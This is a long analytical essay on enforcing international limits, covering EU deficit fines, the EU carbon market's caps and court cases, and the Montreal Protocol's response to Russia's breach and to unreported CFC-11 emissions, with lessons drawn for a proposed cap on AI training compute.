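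A qualified majority in the EU depends on both the number of countries and their populations, but a simpler example shows the effect of reverse voting. Suppose ten ministers have one vote each and a qualified majority is seven. Under ordinary voting, four ministers can block a fine by voting against it or abstaining. Under reverse voting, the fine stands unless seven vote against it. To block a fine, a coalition of countries with excessive deficits would have to be much larger and openly oppose the rule, since abstaining would not stop the fine.

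The procedure had its first real test in July 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. The law required the Commission to recommend a fine, but allowed it to reduce or cancel the amount in exceptional economic circumstances or at the country's reasoned request. Both countries made such a request, and the Commission recommended a fine of zero. Under reverse voting, the recommendation took effect because the ministers did not reject it.

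The 2011 reform made only the last step nearly automatic. Before that step, the Commission had to judge that a government had done too little, and ministers had to agree by an ordinary majority. The Commission could then influence the amount of the sanction. Reversing the final vote gave the Commission more power, but it did not want to use it. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it conceded that it had "refrained from proposing financial sanctions". Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said in 2016 that France had received leeway "because it is France". The Commission had political reasons to hold back, since governments nominate its members and it needs their votes to pass laws.

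The penalty was also badly designed. A fine of 0.2 percent of GDP would have cost Spain about €2 billion when a fifth of its workforce was unemployed. Such a fine raises a deficit of 5 percent to 5.2 percent unless the government makes further cuts. The government may also have to pay more interest if the fine alarms investors. A deduction from next year's fishing quota instead helps correct the overfishing it punishes, because it leaves more fish in the sea. Companies in the EU's carbon market likewise pay a fixed fine for each excess tonne of carbon dioxide, without anyone having to decide whether they deserve it.

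For a compute cap, this suggests that an automatic penalty must also be triggered automatically. If an official must first decide that a run was a breach, or that the developer's response was inadequate, pressure will shift to that decision. The penalty should also be one the enforcer is willing to impose. Temporarily halting chip deliveries would at least reduce a violator's capacity to repeat the breach, whereas a regulator might never impose a very large fine on a national champion.

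### How often governments complied

The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, a panel that advises the Commission, keeps a database of compliance with the EU's fiscal rules. Larch and Santacroce count a country as compliant in a given year if its deficit was within 3 percent of GDP, or above it by no more than half a percentage point for a single year. They ignore legal exceptions and official verdicts, so their figures measure what governments did with their budgets. The figures for the nine countries outside the euro, in the last row of the table below, come from subtracting the 19 euro countries from all 28, and are accurate only to within two or three points.

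| Countries | 1998–2007 | 2008–2011 | 2012–2019 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 (including the UK) | 67% | 33% | 77% | 64% |
| The 19 using the euro by 2019 | 69% | 32% | 76% | 65% |
| The 12 using the euro by 2001 | 73% | 31% | 72% | 65% |
| The 9 outside the euro | about 63% | about 35% | about 79% | about 62% |

Compliance rose from 33 to 77 percent after 2011, but most of the rise probably came from economic recovery. Tax revenue grows and unemployment spending falls in good years, so deficits shrink even if a government does nothing. The 12 oldest euro members complied no more often than before the financial crisis. Countries outside the euro, which the EU cannot fine for deficits, improved more than those inside it. The comparison is rough because many of the non-euro countries joined the EU only in 2004 or later, and because non-euro countries could still lose some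 EU funding. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the threat of near-automatic fines caused the improvement.

The EU has four numerical fiscal rules, which cover the deficit, the deficit adjusted for the economic cycle, debt and spending. Average compliance across the four was 55 percent, ranging from two thirds or more in countries such as Sweden, Denmark and Estonia to one third or less in Portugal, Greece, Italy and France.

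Defenders of the rule reply that it restrained deficits even without fines. A draft of the 2024 reform published by the Council of the EU calls the deficit procedure "effective in influencing fiscal policy". There is some evidence for this assertion. Larch and Santacroce found that compliance with the deficit rule rose between 2011 and 2013 even as economic conditions worsened. Most countries were then in the procedure or under a rescue programme, but they also faced nervous bond investors, and nobody can cleanly separate these causes.

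The distribution of deficits provides better evidence. In a 2018 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found that EU deficits cluster near 3 percent. They estimated that the rule made large deficits less common, but also surpluses. Voters, journalists and lenders can hold a government to a well-known number, and a finance minister can cite it against colleagues who want to spend more. However, López-Villavicencio (2024) concludes from a statistical study of EU countries that strong fiscal rules are not necessary for better fiscal discipline. Governments that dislike debt may be the ones that adopt strict rules and follow them.

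The rule probably reduced the largest deficits somewhat. This helps control public debt, because a government can make up for a bad year with several good ones. A compute cap with the same record would have failed in almost a quarter of cases even in the best period, and developers can't make up for a dangerous model by training smaller ones later.

After 2011, the EU treated countries as broadly compliant with two of the other rules, on spending and the adjusted deficit, if they missed by up to 0.5 percent of GDP. Larch and Santacroce also noticed that average shortfalls then moved towards 0.5 percent. If a compute cap had a tolerance like the 30 percent error allowed for estimates under the EU's AI Act, its drafters should expect developers to use the full margin.

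### Fiscal councils and the 2024 reform

Besides strengthening Eurostat, the EU passed laws between 2011 and 2013 that required euro countries to have independent national bodies to monitor compliance with fiscal rules. These bodies, usually called fiscal councils, assess government forecasts and publish their findings, but they cannot block a budget or impose a penalty. They make it more likely that someone notices a breach early, and may shame a government into acting on it. Countries that had a fiscal council before 2011 have complied with the EU's rules about 20 percentage points more often than the rest, although countries that care about sound budgets are presumably also quicker to set one up.

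In 2024 the EU replaced much of the old system. Each government now agrees with the Council on a path for the growth of its net spending, which excludes interest payments and some other items it does not fully control. The 3 percent limit stayed, but the fines became smaller. After a formal notice, a euro country can owe up to 0.05 percent of GDP every six months until it takes effective action, according to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*. The Commission had argued that lower fines would be easier to use. In the compliance condition, the change lowers F, the fine, in the hope of raising q.

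Early reviews were mixed. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase* reports the European Fiscal Board's view that the Commission relaxed its surveillance during the changeover. In March 2026 the Board called for rigorous enforcement and saw early signs that some governments were raising their spending paths when growth exceeded expectations (European Fiscal Board, 2026).

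The national fiscal councils were not optimistic either. In a survey for the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026), just over a quarter thought their country was likely to meet its 2026 spending target in full. In a later survey by the network, nine of 27 doubted that their country's debt would be falling by the end of the adjustment period, and some calculated that it would rise even if the government followed the agreed path exactly. In *The implementation of the revamped European fiscal rules*, Gordo argues that the councils' limited role weakens the reform. They can warn that a government is about to miss its target, but must leave the response to others.

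### Room for defence spending

Russia's war against Ukraine gave governments a strong reason to spend more on defence. Under a national escape clause, the Council can let a country increase defence spending by up to 1.5 percent of GDP for four years without counting it as a breach. The Council had activated the clause for 16 states by November 2025, according to sofokleous10.gr's *European Commission gives Greece a positive assessment of its budget* (2025), and for 19 a year later, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary*. In June 2026 the Commission added limited flexibility for investments that reduce dependence on fossil fuels.

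There is a reasonable case for the clause, since a rule that left countries undefended would not survive, and a weak neighbour also endangers the others. But the governments that approve the exception also use it. Pieter Hasekamp, the Fiscal Board's chair, warned that it must not become a back door for looser budgets generally, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends fiscal restraint for euro area*. States that signed a compute cap would probably ask for a national security exception too. That exception would do more damage than the EU's, because military models may be among the ones that other states most want to prevent.

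### The proposed fine on Bulgaria

Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, may become the first country to pay a fine for an excessive deficit. Its 2025 deficit was 3.5 percent of GDP, according to Eurostat. The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026) explains that the Commission treated this as within the limit because of the defence clause. The forecast for 2026 was 4.1 percent, too high for the clause to cover, and the Council opened a procedure on 10 July.

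The Council told Bulgaria to limit the growth of its net spending to 4.2 percent. By November the Commission expected growth of 10.7 percent and a deficit of 5 percent of GDP, according to Fakti.bg's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria*. The Commission asked ministers to find that Bulgaria had not taken effective action, which would trigger a fine of up to 0.02 percent of GDP. The ministers were due to decide on 11 December. Hungary faced the same finding, but it does not use the euro, so it risked losing EU funds instead of paying a fine.

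The fine would be about €25 million. Bulgaria's excess spending is 2.3 percent of GDP, or about €2.9 billion, 115 times the fine. No government would change its budget to avoid a fine that small, even if detection and the penalty were certain. The possible suspension of EU funds is a more serious threat, and embarrassment may matter too, especially for a country that has only just joined the euro. Fakti.bg's *EC recommends a fine for Bulgaria over excessive deficit* reports that Bulgaria's finance ministry blamed long political instability, noting that the country had a stable parliamentary majority only from May and a regular 2026 budget only from 24 July.

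Prime Minister Roumen Radev called the proposal unfair because other countries in the procedure were also failing to reduce their deficits, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). He has a point about the past, since Romania had been in the procedure since 2020 and France since 2024. But under the new rules the Commission judges spending growth first, and on that measure Bulgaria is much further over its limit than France. In June the Commission expected French spending to grow by 1.4 percent in 2026 against an agreed 1.2 percent, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*, while Bulgaria exceeded its limit by 6.5 percentage points.

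The Commission therefore has a reason to start with Bulgaria that is unrelated to the country's size. But Bulgaria is also about the easiest euro country to punish. It has less than 2 percent of the euro area's population, and its public debt is around a third of GDP, so a small fine would hardly worry its lenders. If ministers approve the fine, that will be better evidence that the Commission can now start the process than that it would start it against France.

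## Emissions caps in the European carbon market

The EU's Emissions Trading System limits the carbon dioxide that power stations and heavy industry may emit. For its first eight years, each national government set the total for its own companies, and many set it generously. Since 2013, EU law has set a single total for all member countries. National authorities still enforce the system, but the fine for a breach is fixed in advance, and ministers do not vote on it the way finance ministers vote on one another's deficits.

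### How the market works

The European carbon market started in January 2005. Authorities issue a limited number of allowances, each of which covers one tonne of carbon dioxide. Every year a company has an independent verifier check its emissions report and submits the report to the national authority. It must then surrender one allowance for each tonne it emitted. According to the environmental group Bellona (2006), reports were originally due by 31 March and allowances a month later.

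Suppose a steelworks and a power station each hold 100,000 permits. If the steelworks emits 90,000 tonnes, it can sell 10,000 permits to the power station, which may then emit 110,000. Trading moves emissions between companies, but the total stays within the number of permits as long as companies report their emissions honestly. Whoever decides how many permits to issue therefore decides how strict the system is.

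### Generous national plans

For 2005 to 2007, each government wrote a national allocation plan, which set the country's total number of permits and divided them among individual plants. Governments had to give away at least 95 percent of the permits. The European Commission could reject a plan that conflicted with the law's criteria, one of which was that the total should not exceed what was likely to be needed.

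Suppose a permit is worth €20. A government that adds a million permits to its plan gives its companies €20 million without spending anything. The companies can use the permits to emit more or sell them abroad. The extra emissions harm the whole world, while a strict government makes its own companies buy permits from companies in neighbouring countries. As with mackerel, the overall limit was the sum of what governments had allowed themselves.

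Governments also lacked good data. Nobody had collected emissions figures for this exact set of plants, so officials hurriedly asked companies for them. The companies knew that higher figures would probably bring them more permits. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, note that officials cross-checked the answers where they could, but think companies had an incentive to resolve doubts in favour of higher emissions.

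The first verified figures came out in spring 2006. On 25 April the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their companies had emitted 7 and 15 percent less than their permits allowed. Other countries followed, and the price of a permit fell from €29.20 on the Monday of that week to €13.35 on the Friday. Four countries, including Poland, could not report on time because their permit registries were not working yet, according to Mondo Visione's *EU Emissions Trading Scheme Delivers First Verified Emissions Data For Installations* (2006). With later additions and an estimate for Poland, Ellerman and Buchner's figures for 2005 include these:

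| Country | Permits given to plants (millions) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51% |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | +13% |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | +13% |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +4% |
| Italy | 215.8 | 225.3 | −4% |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −6% |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −18% |
| 23 countries together | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | +4% |

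The Climate Action Network, a group of environmental organisations, accused governments of abusing the system under pressure from "their dirty industries", as Thomas (2006) reported in *Pollution permits surplus raises questions about EU emissions scheme*. The breakdown by industry gives this some support. Manufacturers had surplus permits in both western and eastern Europe, and western power companies were the only large group with a shortfall. Governments probably expected power companies to pass the cost on to customers, whereas a steelmaker that raised its prices might lose orders to foreign rivals.

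### Surplus permits or real reductions

A surplus does not prove that a government was too generous. A company may have permits left over because it cut its emissions in order to sell them, or because the winter was mild or business was slow. Ellerman and Buchner would speak of over-allocation only where companies received more permits than they would have needed if the system had not existed. Nobody can observe that amount directly, so they looked for countries where hardly any plant was short of permits. Their measure for a country with a surplus is

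net ratio = net surplus ÷ total surplus of the plants that had one

If some plants in a country have 10 million permits too many and the others are 4 million short, the net surplus is 6 million and the ratio is 6 million divided by 10 million, or 0.6. If no plant is short, the ratio is 1. If a country has a net shortfall, that figure is divided by the plants' total shortfall instead, and the ratio is negative. Lithuania, where only three plants were short, had a ratio of 1.0, and the United Kingdom's was −0.72.

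Ellerman and Buchner treated a ratio above 0.6 as a sign of over-allocation. Countries above that cutoff had issued 29 percent of all permits, and their combined surplus was about 100 million permits, or 5 percent of the EU total. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and part of the surplus may reflect real emissions reductions. Still, the measure separates the countries fairly well and shows that over-allocation was common but far from universal. In *Over-allocation or abatement?*, Ellerman and Buchner (2008) added a second year of data and estimated that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3 percent below the permits issued.

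Companies probably cut some emissions. Verified emissions in 2005 were 3.4 percent below the figures companies had reported for the years around 2002, although the economy had grown by almost 6 percent since then. But those earlier figures may have been inflated. In *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009) used a statistical model to estimate what emissions would have been without the system. For the three years together, they found 376 million surplus permits and 107 million tonnes of real reductions, but also 119 million tonnes of emissions above what the model predicted. The last two figures are so close that a slightly different model could easily change which is larger.

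The surplus would have been larger if the Commission had not reviewed governments' first plans and made them remove 290 million permits. That was about 97 million a year, roughly as much as the over-allocation that remained. Companies could not carry first-period permits over into the next period, and by the end of 2007 these permits were almost worthless.

### The Commission's cuts and the court cases

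Governments' plans for 2008 to 2012 were due at the end of June 2006, six weeks after the Commission had published the first emissions data. Governments now knew about the surplus, but they had the same reasons as before to be generous. Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues (2006), in *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II*, compared the new plans with past emissions and found that together they allowed more emissions than the existing trend would produce. They estimated a 15 percent chance that emissions would stay below the proposed total even if permits cost nothing.

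The Commission, however, now had verified emissions to compare the plans with. It approved those of Denmark, France, Slovenia and the United Kingdom as proposed, but cut the overall total by more than 10 percent, to 2.08 billion permits a year (European Commission, *Emissions trading*, press release, October 2007). Poland had asked for 284.6 million permits a year and got 208.5 million, close to its 2005 emissions of 205.4 million tonnes. In May 2007, the Commission announced that Estonia would get 12.7 million, 47.8 percent less than it had proposed (European Commission, 2007). Estonia had therefore asked for about 24.3 million, nearly twice the 12.6 million tonnes its plants emitted in 2005.

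Poland and Estonia sued the Commission, and both won in September 2009. In *Republic of Poland v Commission of the European Communities* (2009), the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's decision on Poland's plan. The law let each member state set its own total of emission allowances, and the Commission could only check a plan against the legal criteria and reject it. The Commission had exceeded this power by replacing Poland's data with its own and by setting a maximum total.

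On appeal, the Commission argued that it had to judge all plans by the same data and method to treat states equally, and that the market could work only if permits were scarce. Poland replied that the system was meant to meet Europe's international climate commitments at the lowest economic cost, so the Commission should have considered Poland's own economy and how far it had already met its targets. Both arguments are fair, but the Court of Justice of the European Union decided the case on who had the power to set the number of permits. In *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2012), it held that only the EU's legislature could give the Commission that power, even if the Commission's approach would have made the system work better.

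The countries that joined the case mostly took the side one would expect from the 2005 figures. The United Kingdom, whose companies had the largest shortfall, supported the Commission, and Lithuania, Hungary and Slovakia, whose companies had large surpluses, supported Poland. (Denmark was an exception. It supported the Commission on appeal although its companies had had a surplus.)

Poland and Estonia won in court but did not get more permits as a result. In December 2009 the Commission rejected both plans again, mainly because the totals were too high, and this time it did not say what number it would accept (European Commission, 2009). Four months later Poland submitted a new plan with a total of 208.5 million, the number it had gone to court to overturn (EUbusiness, *EU greenlights Polish CO2 emissions allocation plan*, 2010). Estonia also lowered its total to the level the Commission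 had recommended (MLex, *Commission decision on revised Estonian National Allocation Plan (2008-2012)*, 2011).

Both countries needed an approved plan to give their companies legal certainty, so the right to reject a plan gave the Commission nearly as much power as the right to set the emissions cap itself. States that refused to let an international body set their compute caps might still let it reject caps that were too high. Its rejections would matter only if approval brought something the states wanted, such as access to chips.

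### One cap that falls every year

By the time the courts ruled, the EU had already changed the law from 2013 onwards. In December 2008, governments and the European Parliament agreed to replace the national plans with a single EU-wide cap. Countries whose companies had been buying permits from countries that issued them more generously had an obvious reason to agree. Poorer member states had less to gain, but the deal gave them an extra share of the permits to be auctioned and the revenue from selling them.

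The cap started from the average yearly total for 2008 to 2012, after the Commission's cuts, and fell by 1.74 percent a year, which gave an initial figure of 1.927 billion permits for 2013, according to EUbusiness. This percentage, called the linear reduction factor, applies to a fixed base amount rather than to the previous year's cap. With a base of 2 billion permits, a factor of 1.74 percent removes 34.8 million permits a year, and the cap reaches zero after about 57 years. The EU has since raised the factor to 4.3 percent, which would remove 86 million permits a year from the same base and bring the cap to zero after about 23 years.

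The cap now tightens unless someone changes the law, whereas the EU's catch limits for fish and its compute threshold change only when someone makes a new decision. A compute cap could also tighten on a fixed schedule, based on an expected rate of algorithmic progress. The true rate will differ, so someone would still have to correct the schedule. But governments that wanted to stop the tightening would have to openly agree to do so.

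### The fine and the missing permits

Under the 2003 directive that created the market, a company pays a fine of €100 for every tonne it emits without surrendering a permit. The fine was €40 in the first three years, and the €100 rate has risen with inflation since 2013. The company must still surrender the missing permits the following year, and the authorities publish its name.

Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes but surrenders only 90,000 permits, when a permit costs €80, about the price in the third quarter of 2026. Buying the other 10,000 would have cost €800,000. Instead the company pays a fine of €100 per missing permit, or €1 million, and then has to buy the 10,000 permits anyway, so the breach costs it €1.8 million if the price stays the same. If the fine were the only penalty, companies would pay it instead of buying permits once permits cost more than €100, but the duty to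 make up the shortfall means they have to do both.

In the compliance condition (p × q × F > g), the duty reduces the gain from a breach, g, to what a company saves by buying its permits a year late. The fine is a fixed amount per tonne, so q, the chance that a regulator acts on a known breach, is also close to 1. National authorities impose the fine without having to judge how serious the breach was or whether the company had tried hard enough.

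Compliance has been high from early on. The Commission described compliance for 2006 as strong in a statement carried in Mondo Visione's *EU emissions trading* (2007), and in later years it has typically reported that companies surrendered permits on time for about 99 percent of emissions. These figures do not include any emissions that companies concealed from their verifiers.

The market also covers about ten thousand plants, few of which matter much to a government on their own. A breach by one cement works is small, and so is the fine. A compute cap would apply to a handful of very large companies, which a national authority would find much harder to fine. Requiring violators to make up the shortfall would also work less well, because a developer that had to leave its chips idle for as long as the excess training took would still have the model.

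### Verifiers paid by the companies they check

Companies choose and pay their own verifiers, which creates the same conflict of interest as when AI developers hire their own auditors. To limit this conflict, the EU requires verifiers to be independent of the companies they check and accredited by a national body, which can withdraw the accreditation. National authorities also check the results. In Germany, the emissions trading authority reviews detailed reports as well as the verified totals, according to DEHSt's *Emissions trading*.

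Carbon dioxide emissions are also fairly easy to check. A verifier can calculate most of a power station's emissions from the amount and type of fuel it burned, then compare the result with invoices and electricity sales. Training compute has similar records, such as chip-hours and electricity bills, but there are disputes over which operations count towards a training run, a problem that doesn't arise with power stations.

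The verifiers' contribution is hard to determine. Companies could gain by reporting high emissions before 2005 and have mostly gained by reporting low ones since, so the drop between the two sets of figures could reflect overstatement in the first and understatement in the second. High compliance does not resolve this, because overly lenient verifiers would produce the same statistics. A compute cap could avoid some of this doubt by having an international body choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund.

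### Recession, renewables and a loose cap

By 2025 emissions from the covered industries were less than half their 2005 level, according to Mondaq's *The revision of the EU Emissions Trading System*. The cap caused only part of the fall. Factories produced less during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and governments subsidised wind and solar power through separate policies, which reduced the need for coal. Both would have lowered emissions even if permits had been free. Stavros Dimas, the environment commissioner at the time, was defending his own policy when he credited the carbon price with part of the 3 percent fall in 2008, before the downturn took hold (Mondo Visione's *Emissions trading*).

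For years the cap was also higher than emissions. The surplus of permits grew so large that in 2019 the EU began using a market stability reserve, which holds back some of the permits due for auction when too many are in circulation. By the end of 2024 the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion permits from the reserve, according to a Commission text republished by Emirates7. Those permits would have covered about one and a half times the 2.118 billion tonnes that all plants in the system emitted in 2008.

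For much of the system's history, companies complied with a cap that required little of them. Permits have been expensive only since about 2021, and the high compliance since then is better evidence that the penalty works, though it covers only a few years. Whatever caused emissions to fall, there is also evidence for setting the cap at EU level. When governments set their own totals, they twice proposed too many permits, the second time when the surplus was already clear. Since 2013, no government has been able to issue extra permits to its own industry.

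### The revision of 2026

Governments that want a looser cap now have to change EU law, and several tried to in 2026. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* names Italy, Poland and the Czech Republic as the system's main critics, and Spain and the Scandinavian countries as its defenders. In July the Commission proposed lowering the cap more slowly after 2030. The annual reduction, which is due to rise to 4.4 percent of the base amount in 2028, would drop to 3.7 percent for 2031 to 2035 and 1.7 percent for 2036 to 2040. Over those ten years the cap would fall by 27 percent of the base amount instead of 44 percent. Companies that commit to investing in cleaner production could also receive free permits until 2038, four years longer than planned.

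The Commission defends the proposal by arguing that the present factor would bring the cap to zero around 2040, faster than the EU's climate target for that year requires, as HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026) explains. The last few tonnes of emissions may be very expensive to avoid. But the proposal would also let the EU count 260 million international credits, which pay for reductions elsewhere. *Out of balance*, by the German research institute Öko-Institut, warns that a higher cap could weaken the carbon price and prolong the use of fossil fuels.

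Two smaller changes were further along. In October, negotiators for the governments and the Parliament agreed to let the reserve hold 700 million permits, up from 400 million, before any are cancelled. The Commission had wanted to suspend cancellation altogether (Kefeli, 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*). In November, they agreed on about 121 million more free permits for energy-intensive industries up to 2030, after companies and member states complained about a stricter formula (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*).

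The pressure to favour home industry has therefore continued since the national plans ended, but it is harder to act on. A ministry could once add permits for its own companies in a plan it wrote itself. Adding permits now requires a proposal from the Commission, a qualified majority of governments and the consent of the Parliament, and the extra permits also benefit competitors abroad.

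## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Governments agreed to lower the limits to zero, and each government enforces them on its own companies. The treaty has ended nearly all CFC production. But scientists measuring the air discovered that producers had made thousands of tonnes of a banned CFC after 2012 without any government reporting it.

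### Limits, reports and a fund

Each member state has yearly limits on how much of each group of chemicals it may produce and consume. Consumption is calculated from trade figures. The treaty text, which East Germany printed in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), defines it as

consumption = production + imports − exports

If a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFCs, imports 1,000 and exports 4,000, its consumption is 7,000 tonnes. Exports to states outside the treaty stopped reducing this figure in 1993, so if 1,500 of the exported tonnes go to such states, consumption is 8,500 tonnes. Official figures weight each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the damage it does compared with CFC-11.

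Governments license imports and exports, collect figures from companies, and report the totals to the treaty's office in Nairobi, the Ozone Secretariat. Industrialised countries had to stop consuming CFC-11 by 1996 and all other countries by 2010, according to the Australian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society's *Rogue CFC-11 emissions from eastern China* (2020). Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify, but members can change the timetable for a listed chemical with just a decision at their annual meeting. They did so at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. A compute cap that has to fall every year or so would need a similar way to be changed without ratification.

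Rich members pay into the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra costs of compliance in developing countries. The fund can also withhold money. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) reports that Mauritania supplied overdue figures almost immediately after the members threatened to cut off its funding.

Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty. The rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* banned imports of the main CFCs from these states starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members must also discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and may not provide new subsidies or export credits for factories. A meeting of the members can exempt outside states that obey the limits and submit data to prove it. Victor thinks the trade rules and the fund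 were the main reasons so many developing countries joined.

A committee of ten member states, elected for two years, deals with breaches of the treaty. Under its rules, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, a state can accuse another state or report itself, and the Secretariat can also raise a case. The committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A state involved in a case takes no part in writing the committee's recommendations. The full meeting of members makes the final decision and can offer help, issue a caution or suspend a state's rights under the treaty, such as trading rights.

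In its first years the committee mostly pursued missing reports. About half the treaty's members had not submitted their 1993 data by 1995, and Victor found that the committee had paid little attention to the accuracy of the data it did receive. It could deal with a government that admitted a breach or sent no figures, but it was poorly equipped to find production that a government concealed or did not know about.

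### Russia reports its own breach

In 1995 Russia told the treaty's other members that it would miss the deadline of 1 January 1996 for ending nearly all use of CFCs and some related chemicals. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine said the same. Werksman (1996) explains in *Compliance and Transition* that Russia's case was the most serious because Russia was a major supplier to countries inside and outside the treaty.

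Russia wanted the full meeting to grant a five-year grace period. The committee took up the request instead, treated it as a self-reported breach and asked for a plan to return to compliance. Russia was not classed as a developing country, so it did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, was willing to pay, but only once the committee had approved the plan. The committee would not approve it without the baseline figures that Russia had failed to supply for years, and Russia then supplied them.

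The members added trade restrictions in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*. Russia could export the chemicals to treaty members classed as industrialised in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if it ensured that those countries did not re-export them. Russia's aid depended on settling any questions with the committee. Some developing countries wanted a broader export ban, but according to Victor, the final wording did not explicitly stop Russia from selling directly to developing countries.

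Trade also offered a way to check Russia's figures, since one country's exports are another's imports. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31* notes that in 1997 some of the countries Russia had listed as trading partners clarified the details of its 1996 trade. Records of chip sales could allow similar checks under a compute cap.

Russian CFC consumption fell from 20,990 ODP tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, when it should have been zero. In October 1998 Russia signed an agreement to close its factories under an internationally supported programme. The members promised to treat Russia as a state in good standing while it kept to its schedule, but warned that they might otherwise use trade measures to cut off its supply of CFCs (Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, 1998).

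Russia also missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, but it stopped importing and exporting the main chemicals in March 2000 and ended CFC production on 20 December, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*. The members welcomed the closure and recommended further assistance instead of imposing the trade measures. Russia had in effect taken the five years it originally asked for, though it had to report on its progress and accept limits on its exports in the meantime.

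The money's effect is hard to judge because consumption fell by 41 percent in a single year, well before the closure programme began, and Russian industry was shrinking anyway. But the factories closed only after donors had agreed to help. In the compliance condition (p × q × F > g), aid lowers g, the gain from a breach, because it pays for the alternative. The prospect of losing the aid also works as a penalty, and withholding a payment is probably easier for donors than fining a colleague's country is for EU finance ministers.

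### The unreported CFC-11

CFC-11 was used mainly in spray cans and to make foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, so nearly all emissions should have come from "banks", the old foam and equipment that still contained the gas. These emissions should have declined as the banks emptied.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures CFC-11 at a dozen remote sites around the world. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, May 2018) reported that the gas's concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

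A simplified calculation shows how scientists turn a concentration into an estimate of emissions. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys CFC-11 at a slow and fairly steady rate. If nobody emitted any more, the amount in the air would fall by exactly what sunlight destroys. Any smaller fall means that new emissions have replaced part of the loss:

emissions = amount destroyed − observed fall

From 2002 to 2012 the average concentration of CFC-11 was about 247 parts per trillion. One part per trillion corresponds to roughly 24,300 tonnes, so the atmosphere held about 6 million tonnes. If the gas lasts 57.5 years on average, about 104,000 tonnes disappear each year. The observed fall was 2.1 parts per trillion a year, or about 51,000 tonnes, which leaves emissions of about 53,000 tonnes a year.

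Montzka and colleagues estimated 54,000 tonnes using a three-box model, with one box for the lower atmosphere in each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. For 2014 to 2016, the same model gave 67,000 tonnes, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes.

The lifetime of CFC-11 is uncertain. If it were 52 years, the simplified calculation would give emissions of 64,000 tonnes instead of 53,000. But an error in the lifetime would shift the emissions estimates by about the same amount before and after 2012, so it would have little effect on the estimated increase.

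Changes in the winds were a more serious alternative explanation, because they affect how much CFC-11 reaches the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks it down. Detailed atmospheric models suggested that these changes could account for at most half of the increase in the simple estimate. The gap between northern and southern concentrations had also grown by 50 percent, which pointed to new emissions in the north. After 2012, autumn air from eastern Asia that was rich in industrial pollutants began to carry extra CFC-11 to the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii.

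Old foam was unlikely to explain the rise in CFC-11 emissions. The share of CFC-11 escaping each year from existing foam and equipment would have had to double in 15 years. Emissions were also falling in the United States, where the demolition of old buildings should have released the gas early. The researchers concluded that someone was producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

None of these emissions estimates relied on national reports. A government can report only the production it knows about and is willing to disclose, but the air contains gas from both legal and illegal factories. Outsiders could therefore use atmospheric measurements to check what governments reported, which whalers' catch records never allowed them to do.

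### Finding the source

Remote stations can show that global emissions have risen, but they are too far from most sources to locate them. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to detect individual plumes of pollution. The researchers used weather data to simulate the air's path to the stations, then worked out which pattern of emissions best matched the measurements.

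Researchers estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more, plus or minus 3,000, in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. Some of them wrote in Dialogue Earth that most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

By then the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had visited China to look for the source. It went right after the 2018 paper and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among foam manufacturers. *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, published by the agency, noted that much of the industry was in the area the measurements had identified. The investigators could name factories, which no atmospheric model could do, and the measurements showed that these were not isolated cases.

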